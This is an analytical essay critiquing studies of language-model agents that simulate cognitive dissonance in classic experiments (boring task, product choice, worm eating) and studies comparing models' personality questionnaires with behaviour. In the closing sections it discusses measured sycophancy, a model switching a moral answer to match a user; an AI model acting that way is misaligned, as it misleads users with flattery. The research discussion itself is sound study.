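The fixed sentence in step 2 makes it hard to build an agent with low self-esteem, because it gives every agent the same wish for a positive self-image, even one whose life is full of failures. In people, the effect of self-esteem depends on which standards they have in mind. Stone had participants write an essay against their own view and then reminded some of them of their personal standards. Among these, participants with high self-esteem changed their attitudes more than those with low self-esteem. The two groups changed their attitudes equally when they were reminded of normative standards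 (what people in general consider proper) or got no reminder.

The question in step 3 mixes the two kinds of standard. "Self-concepts" are the agent's own, while "objectively irrational" implies a standard that applies to everyone. Matyas and colleagues took the idea of self-standards from *A Self-Standards Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, which was meant to predict when each kind of standard matters, so they could have asked about each separately.

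Step 5 also has a simpler problem in its wording. The prompt asks whether the conflict poses a genuine threat to the agent's positive self-concept and then, "in other words", whether the agent still feels like a good and competent person. A secure agent should answer no to the first and yes to the second. The prompt adds that "No" is the answer for a trivial conflict, and the program treats the agent as secure if the answer is "No". But a model that answered the second question could easily say "Yes" about a secure agent, and the program would then have the agent rationalise an act that didn't trouble it.

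Agents that notice a conflict don't always go on to resolve it (step 6) without being prompted. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) put agents of a different design through a dissonance experiment about lying for money. The agents acknowledged the dissonance but did nothing to relieve it, and none of the designs in the comparison reproduced the human results. The researchers then changed the prompts so that the agents could choose specific actions to reduce the dissonance. In Festinger's theory, discomfort itself drives people to resolve a conflict, but these agents needed prompting to do so. The researchers also found that money hardly motivated the agents, and that a self-reflection module improved the agents' evaluations of the experiment.

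### The versions based on Festinger and Bem

The Festinger version skips the self-standards and the search for self-affirmation. Its prompt contains Festinger's definition of dissonance and a question about whether any of the agent's attitudes, beliefs and acts conflict. If the answer to a second, yes-or-no question confirms a conflict, the program adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the conflict is causing the agent psychological discomfort. Resolution then follows steps 6 and 7.

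Matyas and colleagues describe this detector as covering any logical inconsistency, but its instructions are much narrower. The model must disregard mixed feelings and failures due to accident or lack of ability. It should flag only acts that the agent chose freely, for no apparent good reason, and would feel personally responsible for. It would not flag Festinger's own example of a person who stands in the rain without getting wet, because the person did not choose to stay dry. Later revisions of the theory added personal responsibility. The prompt illustrates a conflict with "I am an honest person" and "I just told a lie", the kind of conflict Aronson had in mind. The Festinger and Aronson agents are therefore less distinct than their names suggest, and similar results from the two provide little evidence about which theory is right.

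Another exclusion covers any act under "a significant external reward or force". In Festinger and Carlsmith's formula, D/(D + C), a larger payment adds to C and gradually reduces the dissonance. Under the prompt's rule, a large enough reward removes it altogether. The instructions therefore build in the theory's main prediction, because if the model follows them, an agent has a conflict to resolve when it lies for $5 but not when it lies for $200.

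Instead of a conflict detector, the Bem version uses three questions from March and Olsen's work on how people decide what is appropriate: what kind of person am I, what kind of situation is this, and what would a person like me do in it? To answer the first, the model reads 25 recent memories and writes three sentences about what the agent's actions reveal about its character. The situation summary answers the second. The model then states what such a person would do. The program stores the answers about character and intention as memories, so a self-description from one step can influence the next.

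Rory, a Bem agent, has agreed, for $200, to tell the next participant that the peg-turning task was enjoyable. The model infers that he follows instructions carefully, perseveres through tedious tasks and "would accept a financial incentive to lie about his opinion". An Aronson agent's wish to be moral might conflict with such a lie, unless the model treated the $200 as a justification. Rory's self-image instead comes to include the lie, and he then describes the task as "surprisingly engaging".

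This procedure captures Bem's idea that people learn about themselves from their own behaviour. But Bem was mainly concerned with attitudes, such as whether a task was enjoyable, whereas the three questions concern character and intention. Matyas and colleagues acknowledge that Bem specified no procedure and that they chose this one. Vezhnevets and colleagues had proposed the same three questions as a general way to make agents behave plausibly before anyone used them to represent self-perception theory. If a Bem agent seems lifelike, that may be due more to this general method than to Bem's theory.

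### Priya and the five dollars

Priya, the simulated participant who agreed to praise the peg-turning task for $5, is a Festinger agent. When the check begins, her prompt contains three attitudes: she finds the task boring, feels sympathy for the experimenter and thinks $5 is too little. It also contains three beliefs: the study is about reactions to repetitive tasks, she should cooperate with people in authority, and $5 is "not enough to make her refuse a reasonable request".

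The model's output lists two conflicts. The first is a clear contradiction, because she was bored but agreed to say that she enjoyed the task. The second, that she thinks $5 is too little but accepts it, is much weaker, because people often do favours for less than they would like, or for nothing.

The model then proposes that Priya could:

- convince herself that $5 is a fair price for a small favour;
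- focus on the experimenter's stress and decide that helping matters more than money; or
- exaggerate the enjoyment she felt during the task.

It chooses the first, which resolves the weaker conflict but not the stronger one. In Festinger and Carlsmith's formula, deciding that the payment is reasonable increases C, which should reduce the pressure to change her opinion of the task. Yet Festinger agents, on average, rated the task as more enjoyable after $5 than after $200, so either other runs produced different thoughts or the ratings rose for some other reason. Counting the stored thoughts by subject (the money, the experimenter or the task) could show which.

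Priya's case is a useful test of whether the detector can find a contradiction that is certainly there, because the researchers' script planted both her agreement and a memory that she found the task tedious. The detector finds the contradiction, but it doesn't strictly follow its instructions, which exclude acts with a justifiable reason. Priya arguably has one, since a stressed experimenter whose colleague is off sick has asked for her help. In early runs, agents treated this plea as sufficient justification, and the size of the payment stopped mattering. Matyas and colleagues responded by mentioning the value of the money several times in the agents' memories.

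### Sandra and the art print

Sandra, an Aronson agent, takes part in a study of consumer products. On a scale from 1 to 8, she rates a blender 7, a framed art print 7 and a coffee maker 5. The experimenter lets her take home either the blender or the print, and she chooses the print. Before she rates the products again, the program checks her behavior against her self-image. According to the model's output, choosing the print over the blender "despite rating them similarly" conflicts with "her self-concept of being rational".

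But Sandra's choice is consistent with her ratings. A consistent chooser takes an item rated at least as high as any other on offer, so with two items at 7, either will do. Sandra had to take one of them. If taking the print was irrational because she had rated the blender equally highly, then taking the blender would have been irrational too, and she had no rational option. Taking the coffee maker over the print would have gone against her ratings, but the experimenter never offered her that choice. The choice also doesn't fit Festinger's definition of dissonance, which FORRT's teaching resource *Cognitive Dissonance* also uses, because "I would not take the print" does not follow from "I rated both 7".

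Sandra's prompt also lacks the self-image she supposedly violated. In step 1, the model described her as "a resilient and community-focused creative" who is proud of her discernment and of noticing unexpected beauty in the present moment. Discernment is the closest of these traits to rationality, and taking home a painting after studying its brushstrokes is consistent with being discerning. The fixed sentence in step 2 does mention being competent, which arguably includes being rational, but every agent receives that sentence, so it isn't part of a self-image specific to Sandra.

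The model probably based its answer on the wording of the question and the memories. The question in step 3 asks first about irrational acts. Sandra's memory recorded that she took the print "despite rating the items as having similar levels of desirability", which suggests a conflict between her choice and her ratings. The memories also describe the choice as a dilemma and, more than once, as difficult. If this explanation is right, the error is a prompt artefact, but one transcript can't show how common such errors are.

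Sandra's stated self-image may partly be a product of the experiment. Less than half an hour earlier, she had completed a self-affirmation exercise in which she chose spontaneity as her most important value and wrote about joining a community mural project on impulse. The model infers her standards from her whole memory stream, which includes this exercise. "Community-focused creative" and the beauty of the present moment closely resemble what she wrote about the mural. If the exercise did shape her self-image, it changed the standard by which the program judged her, as well as protecting her self-image from threat. Picking a picture because it appeals to her fits that self-image.

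Psychologists do expect dissonance after a choice like Sandra's. People who choose between two attractive items give up the good features of the one they reject, and afterwards they tend to think better of the chosen item and worse of the other. Sandra "loves" the blender she gave up, according to her listed attitudes, so rejecting it could reasonably bother her. But the model's explanation left out this loss. The model reported dissonance where the theory predicts it, but for a reason the theory doesn't give, and a researcher who looked only at her ratings might never notice the mistake.

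In this run, the alarm had little effect. The model identified Sandra's recent affirmation of her spontaneity, classified the conflict as no threat and wrote that she appreciates the print's beauty while still valuing the blender's practicality. Without the exercise, the same alarm would have led to three proposed resolutions and a rationalising thought just before she rated the products again. A thought in favour of the print would probably have raised its rating, which is the effect the experiment is meant to produce.

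### How often is the detector wrong?

Matyas and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor how often the detectors fired, but they describe unwanted alarms during development. When the program started every agent's day in the same place, such as a café, some agents experienced dissonance because the setting didn't suit their personality. Others became suspicious when the experimenter presented the ratings as work for manufacturers. Not all of these alarms were errors, since an agent that distrusts corporations has a real conflict when it works for them. Matyas and colleagues let each agent generate its own starting place and gave the agents in the product study a memory of having "no ethical concerns" about taking part. These changes removed particular triggers, but they don't show how often the detectors fire when there is no conflict.

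Using Gemma 2 both to act and to check the action makes errors harder to catch. If the model draws the wrong conclusion from equal ratings, it may do so both when it writes Sandra's memories and when it judges her by them. Using one model for both roles is defensible as a simulation of a person, because people also judge their conduct with the same mind that produced it, and they can feel foolish about sensible choices. But Matyas and colleagues intend the Aronson detector to fire only when behaviour contradicts the agent's view of itself, so an alarm about a self-image the agent lacks is an error, however human it may seem. A different model could judge the actions instead, but it might make errors of its own.

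The detectors also don't measure severity in a usable way. Both prompts ask for the degree of conflict, but the answer is a sentence or two of text, and the program uses only whether there is a conflict. A lie to a stranger and a choice between two equally good products can therefore have the same consequences. A rating from 0 to 10 would be noisy, but it would let researchers set a threshold and check whether Priya's conflict scored higher than Sandra's.

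To measure false alarms, a researcher could save the text that the detector receives at many steps, from many agents, and sort the cases into those with and without a real conflict. People who don't know the purpose of the test should do the sorting. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the detector reports a conflict, and the hit rate is the share of real conflicts that it finds. Both are necessary, because a detector that always wrote "No conflicts" would never raise a false alarm. Small changes to the prompt would then help to show what sets it off. Sandra's case could be tested in four ways:

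| Change to Sandra's prompt | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Record the choice without "despite", "dilemma" or "difficult" | If the alarm stops, the wording of the memory caused it |
| Replace "irrational, incompetent, or immoral" with "ungenerous, cowardly, or vain" | If the model now reports a conflict with a generous self-image, it is taking the self-image from the question |
| Give her another agent's self-standards | If the answer stays the same, the detector is not using her self-image |
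| Have her take the coffee maker over the print for no reason | An alarm would be justified, since she had rated the print higher and prides herself on being discerning |

Even a low false-alarm rate could matter, because the program repeats the check every two simulated minutes. If the detector wrongly reports a conflict in 5% of harmless steps, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 harmless steps is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Each false alarm may leave a rationalising thought in memory. Showing with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent harmless cases, even if the detector raised no false alarms.

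If Matyas and colleagues kept their logs, they may already have enough data for a first estimate of how often the detector raises false alarms. In one condition of the product study, agents choose between two items that they rated at least three points apart. An agent that takes the higher-rated item has done nothing inconsistent and given up little, so an alarm about its choice is almost certainly false. If alarms are as common after these choices as after choices between items with similar ratings, the detector can't explain why the two conditions lead to different ratings.

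## Agents with memories in three classic experiments on attitude change

Matyas and colleagues tested their agents in simulated versions of three well-known psychology experiments, published in 1956, 1959 and 1975. They ran each condition 50 times with each of the three theory-based agents. For comparison, they also ran a plain-model agent, which gets the same role-playing instructions and summary of its situation but has no conflict detector and isn't asked what kind of person it is.

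The theory-based agents reproduced most of the original results, but only after Matyas and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted the agents and the scenes with that aim. They have also published two versions of the paper and rebuilt the Bem agent in between. Its results changed a great deal, while the figures for the other agents stayed the same. (The earlier version names the plain model as Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and the revised one names Gemma 2. Since the figures are identical, this is probably a corrected description and not a new set of runs.)

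### Choosing between two products

In Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment, people rated consumer items on an eight-point scale, chose one of two to take home, and then rated the items again. As Sharot (2010) recounts, they rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, and many later studies found the same. Brehm also varied the difficulty of the choice by offering some people two items they had rated about one point apart and others two items about three points apart. Dissonance theory predicts a larger shift in ratings after the harder choice, because people had rejected an item they liked nearly as much as the one they chose.

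The agents rated three products drawn at random from a list of ten. In the hard condition, they chose between two products they had rated within one point of each other, and in the easy condition, between two they had rated at least three points apart. The table shows the average change in the rating of the chosen product.

| Choice | Original study | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent, earlier version | Bem agent, revised version | Plain-model agent |
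|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Easy | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.24 | −0.50 | 0.02 |

The Festinger and Aronson agents show the expected difference, which is too large to be chance. Their standard errors, which indicate how much an average would vary if someone repeated the runs, are between 0.10 and 0.24. The plain-model agent hardly changes its ratings.

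Both versions of the Bem agent fit less well. In the original version, ratings rose about three quarters as much after easy choices as after hard ones, so difficulty made little difference. The revised agent rates a product half a point lower after choosing it easily, which none of the three theories predicts. This is possibly because a product rated three points above another is usually near the top of the scale, where its rating has much more room to fall than to rise. The same limit applies to the other agents and may exaggerate their difference between hard and easy choices.

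The two conditions also differ in wording, as only agents in the hard condition receive a sentence describing the choice as a "dilemma" between similarly desirable items. This sentence alone could trigger a conflict detector, as may have happened with Sandra and the art print. Matyas and colleagues set out to measure changes in both products, but their results table covers only the chosen one, so it can't show whether the rejected product lost value as it did in Brehm's study.

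### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that an experiment in which people rate, choose and rate again will show a shift in ratings even if nobody's preferences change. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes something, and the choice gives more information. If someone rates one print 7 and another 6 and then takes the first, they probably do prefer it, perhaps by more than one point. If they take the second, they may have preferred it all along. In both cases, their second ratings will tend to favour the chosen print more than their first ratings did.

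Suppose 100 people rate print A one point above print B. Their preferences are stable, so A is still one point ahead on average when they rate the prints again. The 75 people who chose A now put it 1.4 points ahead, and the 25 who chose B put B ahead by 0.2 (0.75 × 1.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 1). Relative to the other print, the chosen print has gained 0.4 points in the first group and 1.2 in the second. A researcher could easily mistake this average gain of 0.6 points for attitude change.

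Brehm left out the people who chose the lower-rated item, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the 75 who remain still show a gain of 0.4, while a comparison group that made no choice would show none.

The objection also applies to the contrast between hard and easy choices. When two items' ratings are far apart, nearly everyone takes the higher-rated one, so the choice adds little information to the ratings. Ratings that start far apart also tend to move closer together the second time, because some of the original gap was due to error. Both effects make the shift smaller after an easy choice.

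To test their argument, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before ranking them again, and the other half chose only after the second ranking. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing can't have caused the change in the second group, because those students hadn't yet chosen and didn't know they would. In a second study, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they picked. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when students chose before the second ranking and 0.94 when they chose after it. Choosing may therefore have had a real effect, although this difference was just short of significance (*P* = .06).

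Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though it holds in part. They also pointed to experiments in which people chose blindly, without knowing which item they were getting. Such a choice can't reveal a preference, yet people's ratings of the items still moved apart afterwards. The most reasonable position now seems to be the one in the title of another reply, *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014).

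The plain-model baseline partly addresses the objection in the agents' case. The plain-model agents also rated, chose and rated again, but the chosen product's rating rose by only 0.20 after a hard choice. So the procedure doesn't produce a large shift in every agent.

But the artefact depends on how noisy the ratings are, and the theory-based agents' ratings may be noisier because these agents write new attitudes, thoughts or descriptions of themselves at every step. Judging by the standard errors, the changes in rating after a hard choice had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for Festinger agents and 1.0 for plain-model agents. Some of the extra variation may come from real differences between agents in attitude change, and some may be the kind of noise that worried Chen and Risen.

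A researcher could settle the question fairly easily by copying each agent just before its choice. In one copy, the program would record that the agent took the first product, and in the other that it took the second. The agent's existing preferences would then not affect which product counts as chosen, so any remaining shift towards that product would be an effect of the recorded choice.

### The boring task

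Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply to the usual induced-compliance experiment, because everyone agrees to do what the experimenter asks, so nobody's choice reveals anything. In Festinger and Carlsmith's version, participants did a dull task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. A comparison group rated the task without having praised it to anyone. On a scale from −5 to +5, average enjoyment was 1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20 and −0.45 in the comparison group.

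Matyas and colleagues raised the payments to $5 and $200. Their agents spent ten simulated minutes turning pegs, and then the program gave them a memory of agreeing to the experimenter's request. They then talked to the next participant, Bob, played by the game master. Agents in the control condition agreed only to tell Bob what they thought of the task, and were not paid. The table shows average enjoyment on the original scale.

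| Condition | Original study | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent, earlier version | Plain-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.07 | 1.33 |
| Control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.03 | 0.40 |

The revised Bem agent's averages were similar, at 0.94 for the small payment and −0.02 for the large one.

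All three theory-based agents rated the task as more enjoyable after the small payment than after the large one, as people did. But the Aronson agent's rating also rose substantially after the large payment. Compared with the control condition, its rating rose by 1.58 after the small payment and by 1.20 after the large one, about three quarters as much. In the original experiment, the rise after the large payment was less than a quarter of the rise after the small one (0.40 compared with 1.80).

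The plain-model agent rated the task as enjoyable at both levels of pay, giving it 1.15 after the small payment and 1.33 after the large one. Matyas and colleagues describe its enjoyment as increasing with the payment, but the difference is about the size of its standard error. Although they also write that this agent shows no attitude change in any condition, in their own figures its rating was 0.75 higher than in the control condition after the small payment and 0.93 higher after the large one. Both differences are at least four times their standard errors.

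This resembles the larger part of the result with the Putin essays, where GPT-4o's ratings followed what it had written whether or not the prompt offered a choice. Here the plain model's ratings follow the praise that its memory records, whatever the payment. (Being paid at all could also have contributed, since the control agents received nothing.)

The theory therefore isn't needed to explain why agents rate the task higher after praising it for $5. The Festinger agent's rating rose by 0.70 over its control condition, slightly less than the plain model's. Unlike the plain model, though, the theory-based agents give a low rating after $200. The conflict detector alone can't explain this, because it should find no conflict when an agent is well paid, and the agent should then act like the plain model. The more likely cause is the step in which the agent writes down its attitudes. A prompt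 that keeps repeating that the agent finds the task boring, as Priya's did, may cancel the influence of the praise. Removing the detector but keeping the attitudes would show how much each contributes.

The difference in results between the two payments also follows partly from the instructions, since the Festinger agent's detector ignores well-rewarded acts and the agents' memories include which payment is large. The result therefore shows that the model can apply the theory's rule, but not that it would weigh payments this way without such instructions.

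The Bem agent is more interesting because its three questions contain no rule about rewards. It reads the same memories as the plain-model agent, yet only the Bem agent reports enjoying the task less after the larger payment. Asking what kind of person would do this in this situation seems to make the model consider the payment. However, the model still learns from the memories which payment is small.

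The other survey questions provide less support. Festinger and Carlsmith's participants were also more willing to take part in a similar study after the small payment (1.20) than after the large one (−0.25). The Festinger agent shows a small difference in the same direction (0.44 and 0.26), but the Aronson agent (−0.14 and 0.22) and the earlier Bem agent (0.34 and 0.87) differ in the opposite direction. The plain-model agent (0.83 and 0.32) comes closer to the human pattern than the Aronson and Bem agents do. Matyas and colleagues followed earlier practice in treating enjoyment as the main measure, but using only willingness to take part would lead to quite different conclusions about which agent resembles people.

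Participants also rated how much they had learned and how important the study was, both on scales from 0 to 10. People's averages for learning were between 5 and 7. No agent's average on either question was much above 1, and several were below zero, which is impossible on this scale, so the program must have recorded or converted the answers in some other way. Until Matyas and colleagues explain how, comparisons between the agents' enjoyment scores and the original ones are also uncertain, though comparisons between agents are less affected.

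### Waiting to eat a worm

In Comer and Laird's 1975 experiment, the experimenter told participants that they would have to eat a dead earthworm. After they had waited for a while with the worm in front of them, the experimenter unexpectedly let them choose a harmless task instead. 80% still chose to eat the worm, while nobody did in a group that had expected a choice from the start. The usual explanation is that people try to make sense of unpleasant things they expect to do, for instance by coming to see themselves as brave, and that this new view of themselves or of the task then affects what they choose.

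The agents waited ten simulated minutes at a table with a worm, a fork and a ruler. The experimenter then returned, apologised for a mistake in the instructions and let them choose whether to eat the worm or measure it. In the comparison condition, agents knew throughout that they had this choice.

| Share that ate the worm | Original study | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent, earlier version | Plain-model agent |
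|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to have to eat it | 80% | 60% | 78% | 4% | 0% |
| Expected a choice | 0% | 22% | 20% | 2% | 0% |

The Festinger and Aronson agents reproduce the effect of expecting to eat the worm, and the Aronson agents nearly match the human figure. But about a fifth of each group ate the worm even when they had expected a choice, which no human participant did. Perhaps some of them treated eating it as an adventure, as agents did in early runs.

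The published standard errors are too small. Matyas and colleagues report a standard error of 0.98 percentage points for the Festinger agent's 60%, but with 50 yes-or-no outcomes it should be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 6.9 points. Dividing by √50 twice gives the published figure, and the same is true for the Aronson agent. The effect of expectation is still clear with the corrected errors, but the gap between the Festinger and Aronson agents (60% and 78%) is only about twice its corrected standard error, so it is weak evidence that the two designs differ.

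The plain-model agent ate the worm 0% of the time, even though its memory also recorded that it was going to eat it. This helps to rule out the explanation that agents simply carry out whatever plan is in their memory. Something in the Festinger and Aronson designs makes the difference, and the rationalising thoughts are an obvious candidate. But Matyas and colleagues measure only a single act and report no ratings of the worm or of the agent's self-image, so they can't show that the agents that ate the worm had first changed their view of the worm or of themselves.

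The Bem agent's results depend heavily on how researchers turn Bem's theory into a program. In the earlier version, the agent almost never ate the worm, and Matyas and colleagues counted this as a success because the theory predicts no rationalising before an act. In the revised version, 86% of Bem agents ate the worm. This also counts as a success, because Matyas and colleagues now treat the commitment to eat the worm as the behaviour from which the human participants drew conclusions about themselves.

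Both readings of Bem are defensible. But if results of 4% and 86% can both count as confirmation that an agent captures his theory, the worm experiment doesn't test whether it does. For it to be a test, researchers would have to decide in advance whether a commitment counts as behaviour.

### Writing about a value first

Claude Steele and others found that people change their attitudes less, or not at all, after self-affirmation before an experiment. Matyas and colleagues added a six-minute writing exercise, like the one Sandra completed, to all three simulations.

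The Aronson agent's ratings then shifted much less in the first two experiments, and fewer of these agents ate the worm. This is close to what the agent's program prescribes, since a recent affirmation can make the agent skip the rationalising thought. The result confirms that the model follows these steps, which isn't trivial for a small model, but is little independent evidence for Aronson's theory.

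In the earlier version, the exercise affected the Aronson agent but had little effect on the Festinger and Bem agents. In the revised version, it reduces the effects in all three. The program now sets the value that each agent writes about, which is rationality or logical thinking before the worm experiment, and respect for authority and helpfulness before the other two. Matyas and colleagues explain that the Festinger and Bem agents need a value that bears on the task, whereas the Aronson agent responds to any value. They cite studies of humans that suggest affirmations help partly by justifying the act.

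But the chosen values could explain the results more simply. An agent that values helpfulness has a reason to do the stressed experimenter a favour, so it has less need to persuade itself that the task was fun. An agent that values rationality has a reason to measure the worm instead of eating it. Neither agent has to feel more secure about itself. A useful comparison would have agents only read about helpfulness or rationality, or write about someone else's commitment to it. If the effect were the same, the values alone would explain it.

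After the revision, the worm experiment no longer distinguishes between the theories, and the writing exercise does so only when the value is unrelated to the task.

### Adjusting the scenes until the effects appeared

Matyas and colleagues openly report that these results took a lot of work. In early runs of the boring task, agents often didn't find it boring. They treated turning pegs as meditation or as a test of concentration, so they had no dull experience to misrepresent. Fixing this required three changes. The experimenter now explains that the task tests neither skill nor focus, the prompt asks only for a simple next action with the pegboard, and a memory states that the agent finds the task "tedious and somewhat boring".

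In the product study, Matyas and colleagues first used a fixed list of items that they expected agents to value highly, such as wireless headphones, or hardly at all, such as a wooden spoon. Agents often took the cheap item and criticised surveillance, consumer technology or capitalism. Matyas and colleagues therefore had the experimenter define desirability as "net usefulness" each time agents rated an item, in addition to using the memory that addressed their distrust of the manufacturers.

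Agents in the worm experiment raised objections about animal welfare and consent, and one pointed out that the study didn't comply with the rules of ethics boards. Others considered worms a reasonable source of protein. This was partly because every agent started the day in a library and was interested in taking part in a study, which led some to act like academics. Varying the starting places also reduced this problem. Agents became annoyed when the experimenter left the room, until the script presented the wait as a planned part of the study.

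Self-affirmation was meant to reduce attitude change, but at first it had the opposite effect. Writing about their values made agents more alert to anything in the experiment that might violate those values, so the Aronson agent found more conflicts and changed its attitudes more. The exercise reduced attitude change only after the other adjustments had removed most of what the agents might object to.

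Matyas and colleagues treat these failures mainly as a guide to the hidden assumptions of the original experiments, but they are also evidence about the model. An agent that distrusts consumer technology and turns down the headphones is acting in line with its stated attitude, so the early agents may have been quite consistent, but about values that the experimenters hadn't planned for. Counting how often this happened would have directly measured whether agents act on their attitudes, without relying on a conflict written into the script.

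Matyas and colleagues made adjustments and retested the theory-based agents until they produced the known effects, so the final figures can't count as an independent test of the agents. Some adjustments were reasonable preparation, since the experiment only makes sense if the task is boring. Others, such as repeating how little $5 is worth, directly influence the comparison that the experiment is supposed to test.

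Matyas and colleagues say that, unlike Lehr and colleagues, they are modelling psychological theories and not testing the language model, and that the adjustments reveal conditions the original theories left unstated. This is a fair description of most of their results. The results fit less well with their further argument that the shifts come from the agents' design and not from the model, because the plain model rated the boring task as more enjoyable after praising it.

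They also call for systematic checks of robustness, such as rewording the prompts and removing individual reasoning steps, and note that other ways of programming the same theories might give different numbers. The two Bem agents did give different numbers. A stricter check would be to stop adjusting the agents' programs and then run an experiment that wasn't used to adjust them. One candidate is a 1959 study by Aronson and Mills, which found that people like a group more after a severe initiation than after a mild one. If the agents showed the same effect on the first attempt, with no memories telling them how severe the initiation was, that would be much better evidence that the programs capture something general about attitude change.

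## Personality questionnaires compared with behaviour

In many studies of consistency in language models, researchers give a model a personality questionnaire, have the same model do something else, and check whether its behaviour matches its answers. These studies involve no simulated life or scripted conflict, and the model usually answers as itself, with no persona description beyond a line such as "You are a helpful assistant".

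An early study, *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2024), paired each of 180 statements from three personality questionnaires with a scenario that offered two opposite actions. For example, "You shirk your duties" was paired with a scenario in which someone points out a mistake in your work, and you either take responsibility or shirk it. The models rated from 1 to 7 how well each statement described them, and then, on a similar scale, which action suited them better. A pair counted as consistent if the ratings were at most one point apart. Only five of the 12 models gave answers that were usable and reliable enough to analyse. On average, 56.8% of their pairs were consistent, compared with 84.7% for 16 people. GPT-4 did much better than the other models, with 78.9%.

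This way of counting is lenient. Vicuna-33b, an open model from 2023, was consistent on 52% of pairs even though its two sets of ratings correlated only .06. More importantly, the "action" was another questionnaire answer. The models had no actual duties to neglect, and many of the scenarios restate the statement they are paired with. The study therefore compared self-reports with each other, and showed that most of these older models answered inconsistently when the question changed form.

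### Six traits and a card game

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave tasks to 12 instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger ones included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B.

Han and colleagues gave the models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and stick to goals. They repeated everything 27 times per model, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and three temperatures (which set how randomly the model picks words). They had already found that instruction tuning made self-reports steadier in six small models, with answers on five of the six traits varying less after tuning. The traits also correlated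 more as they do in people, with models that rated themselves more conscientious also reporting more self-regulation.

The tasks came from psychology experiments:

- **Risk:** the model plays a card game.
- **Bias:** it assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions, says how confident it is, and later rates its confidence in the same answers again. One score measures overconfidence and another measures how far the two ratings differ.
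- **Conformity:** it answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, and then gets the same question from a user who favours the opposite answer. Switching counts as sycophancy.

In the card game, the prompt describes 32 face-down cards and gives the number and point value of the good and bad ones. Good cards add points, while a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model is told to maximise its points and to reply only with the number of cards it will turn over. A higher number counts as more willingness to take risks.

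The number of cards a model chooses to turn may not measure a personality trait. Suppose 31 good cards each gain 20 points and one bad card loses 250. Turning another card is worthwhile as long as 20 times the number of good cards left is more than 250, so turning 19 cards gives the highest expected score. A model that can do this calculation should answer 19 however adventurous it says it is, and one that can't may pick a number for reasons unrelated to risk.

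For most pairs of trait and task, Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the link. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks and conscientious people fewer. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. That share was highest for agreeableness (75%) and lowest for neuroticism (30%).

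If the traits were unrelated to the tasks, only about 5% of the links should have been significant, not 24%. The excess might mean that self-reports are related to behaviour in ways that don't resemble the human pattern. But runs that share a prompt and a temperature are not fully independent, which can also produce too many significant results.

### Counting only the direction

Han and colleagues also counted how often the link between a model's trait score and its task behaviour ran in the direction expected in humans, whether or not the link was statistically significant. Of the 28 trait-task pairs with a clear human prediction, most models matched about half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 18 (64%), GPT-4o 19 (68%) and Qwen3 235B 23 (82%), though only Qwen's score was clearly above chance.

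This score ignores the size of a link. When all the models are pooled, self-regulation has a coefficient of 0.01 for risk-taking. This is practically zero, but it counts as a failure because the predicted direction is negative, whereas −0.01 would have counted as a success.

The score also makes weak links between traits and behaviour look like failures, and these links are weak in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by largely the same team, note that broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about .20 in people. A sample of 27 independent runs will show the right direction only about 69% of the time if the true correlation is .10, and about 84% of the time if it is .20. Even a perfectly human-like model should therefore score below 100%, and the three larger models score roughly what links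 of human size would produce.

A more basic problem with the design is that the questionnaire and the game took place in separate conversations. Han and colleagues looked for links within each model, for instance whether GPT-4o turned over fewer cards on the runs in which it described itself as more conscientious. But if GPT-4o answers 5 instead of 4 by chance in one conversation, that can't affect what it does in another. The conversations shared a system prompt and a temperature, but the analysis adjusted for both. This left very little for the traits to predict, so a result near 50% could come from the design as easily as from the models.

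### The agreeable persona

Han and colleagues also tried to change the traits directly by giving the models a persona description that used words for an agreeable character. They report an effect of 3.95 on self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 on sycophancy.

These figures measure how well a score predicts whether the model had been given the persona, not points on a rating scale. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (e^3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Across three ways of writing the persona, the figure for self-report ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 and the figure for sycophancy from −0.05 to 0.32. The sycophancy effect was statistically significant in at least one of the three, so the persona did sometimes affect behaviour. A persona with strong self-regulation also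 changed self-reports but had no detectable effect on the card game.

The gap is large, but the questionnaire matches the persona more closely than the behavioural task does. A model can answer questions about agreeableness by repeating what its prompt has just told it. To change its sycophancy score, it has to infer that an agreeable character would reverse a moral judgement because a user disagreed, though some agreeable people would politely keep their view. The result is good evidence that a questionnaire can't confirm that a persona description will affect behaviour. It is weaker evidence that personas don't affect behaviour, since Han and colleagues tested only one task for each persona.

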